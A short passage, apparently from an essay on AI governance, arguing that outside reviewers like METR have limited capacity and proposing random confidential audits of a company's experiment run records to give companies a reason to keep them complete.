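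Outside review is the most limited resource. METR spent roughly 27 person-weeks on one broad question at one company, so outsiders can't routinely examine experiments at that depth. They are most useful where a company has a strong interest in the answer, such as whether it has crossed one of its own safety thresholds. They could also pick a few experiments at random each month and read the full run records in confidence. Because the company wouldn't know which experiments they would choose, it would have a reason to keep all its records in order.
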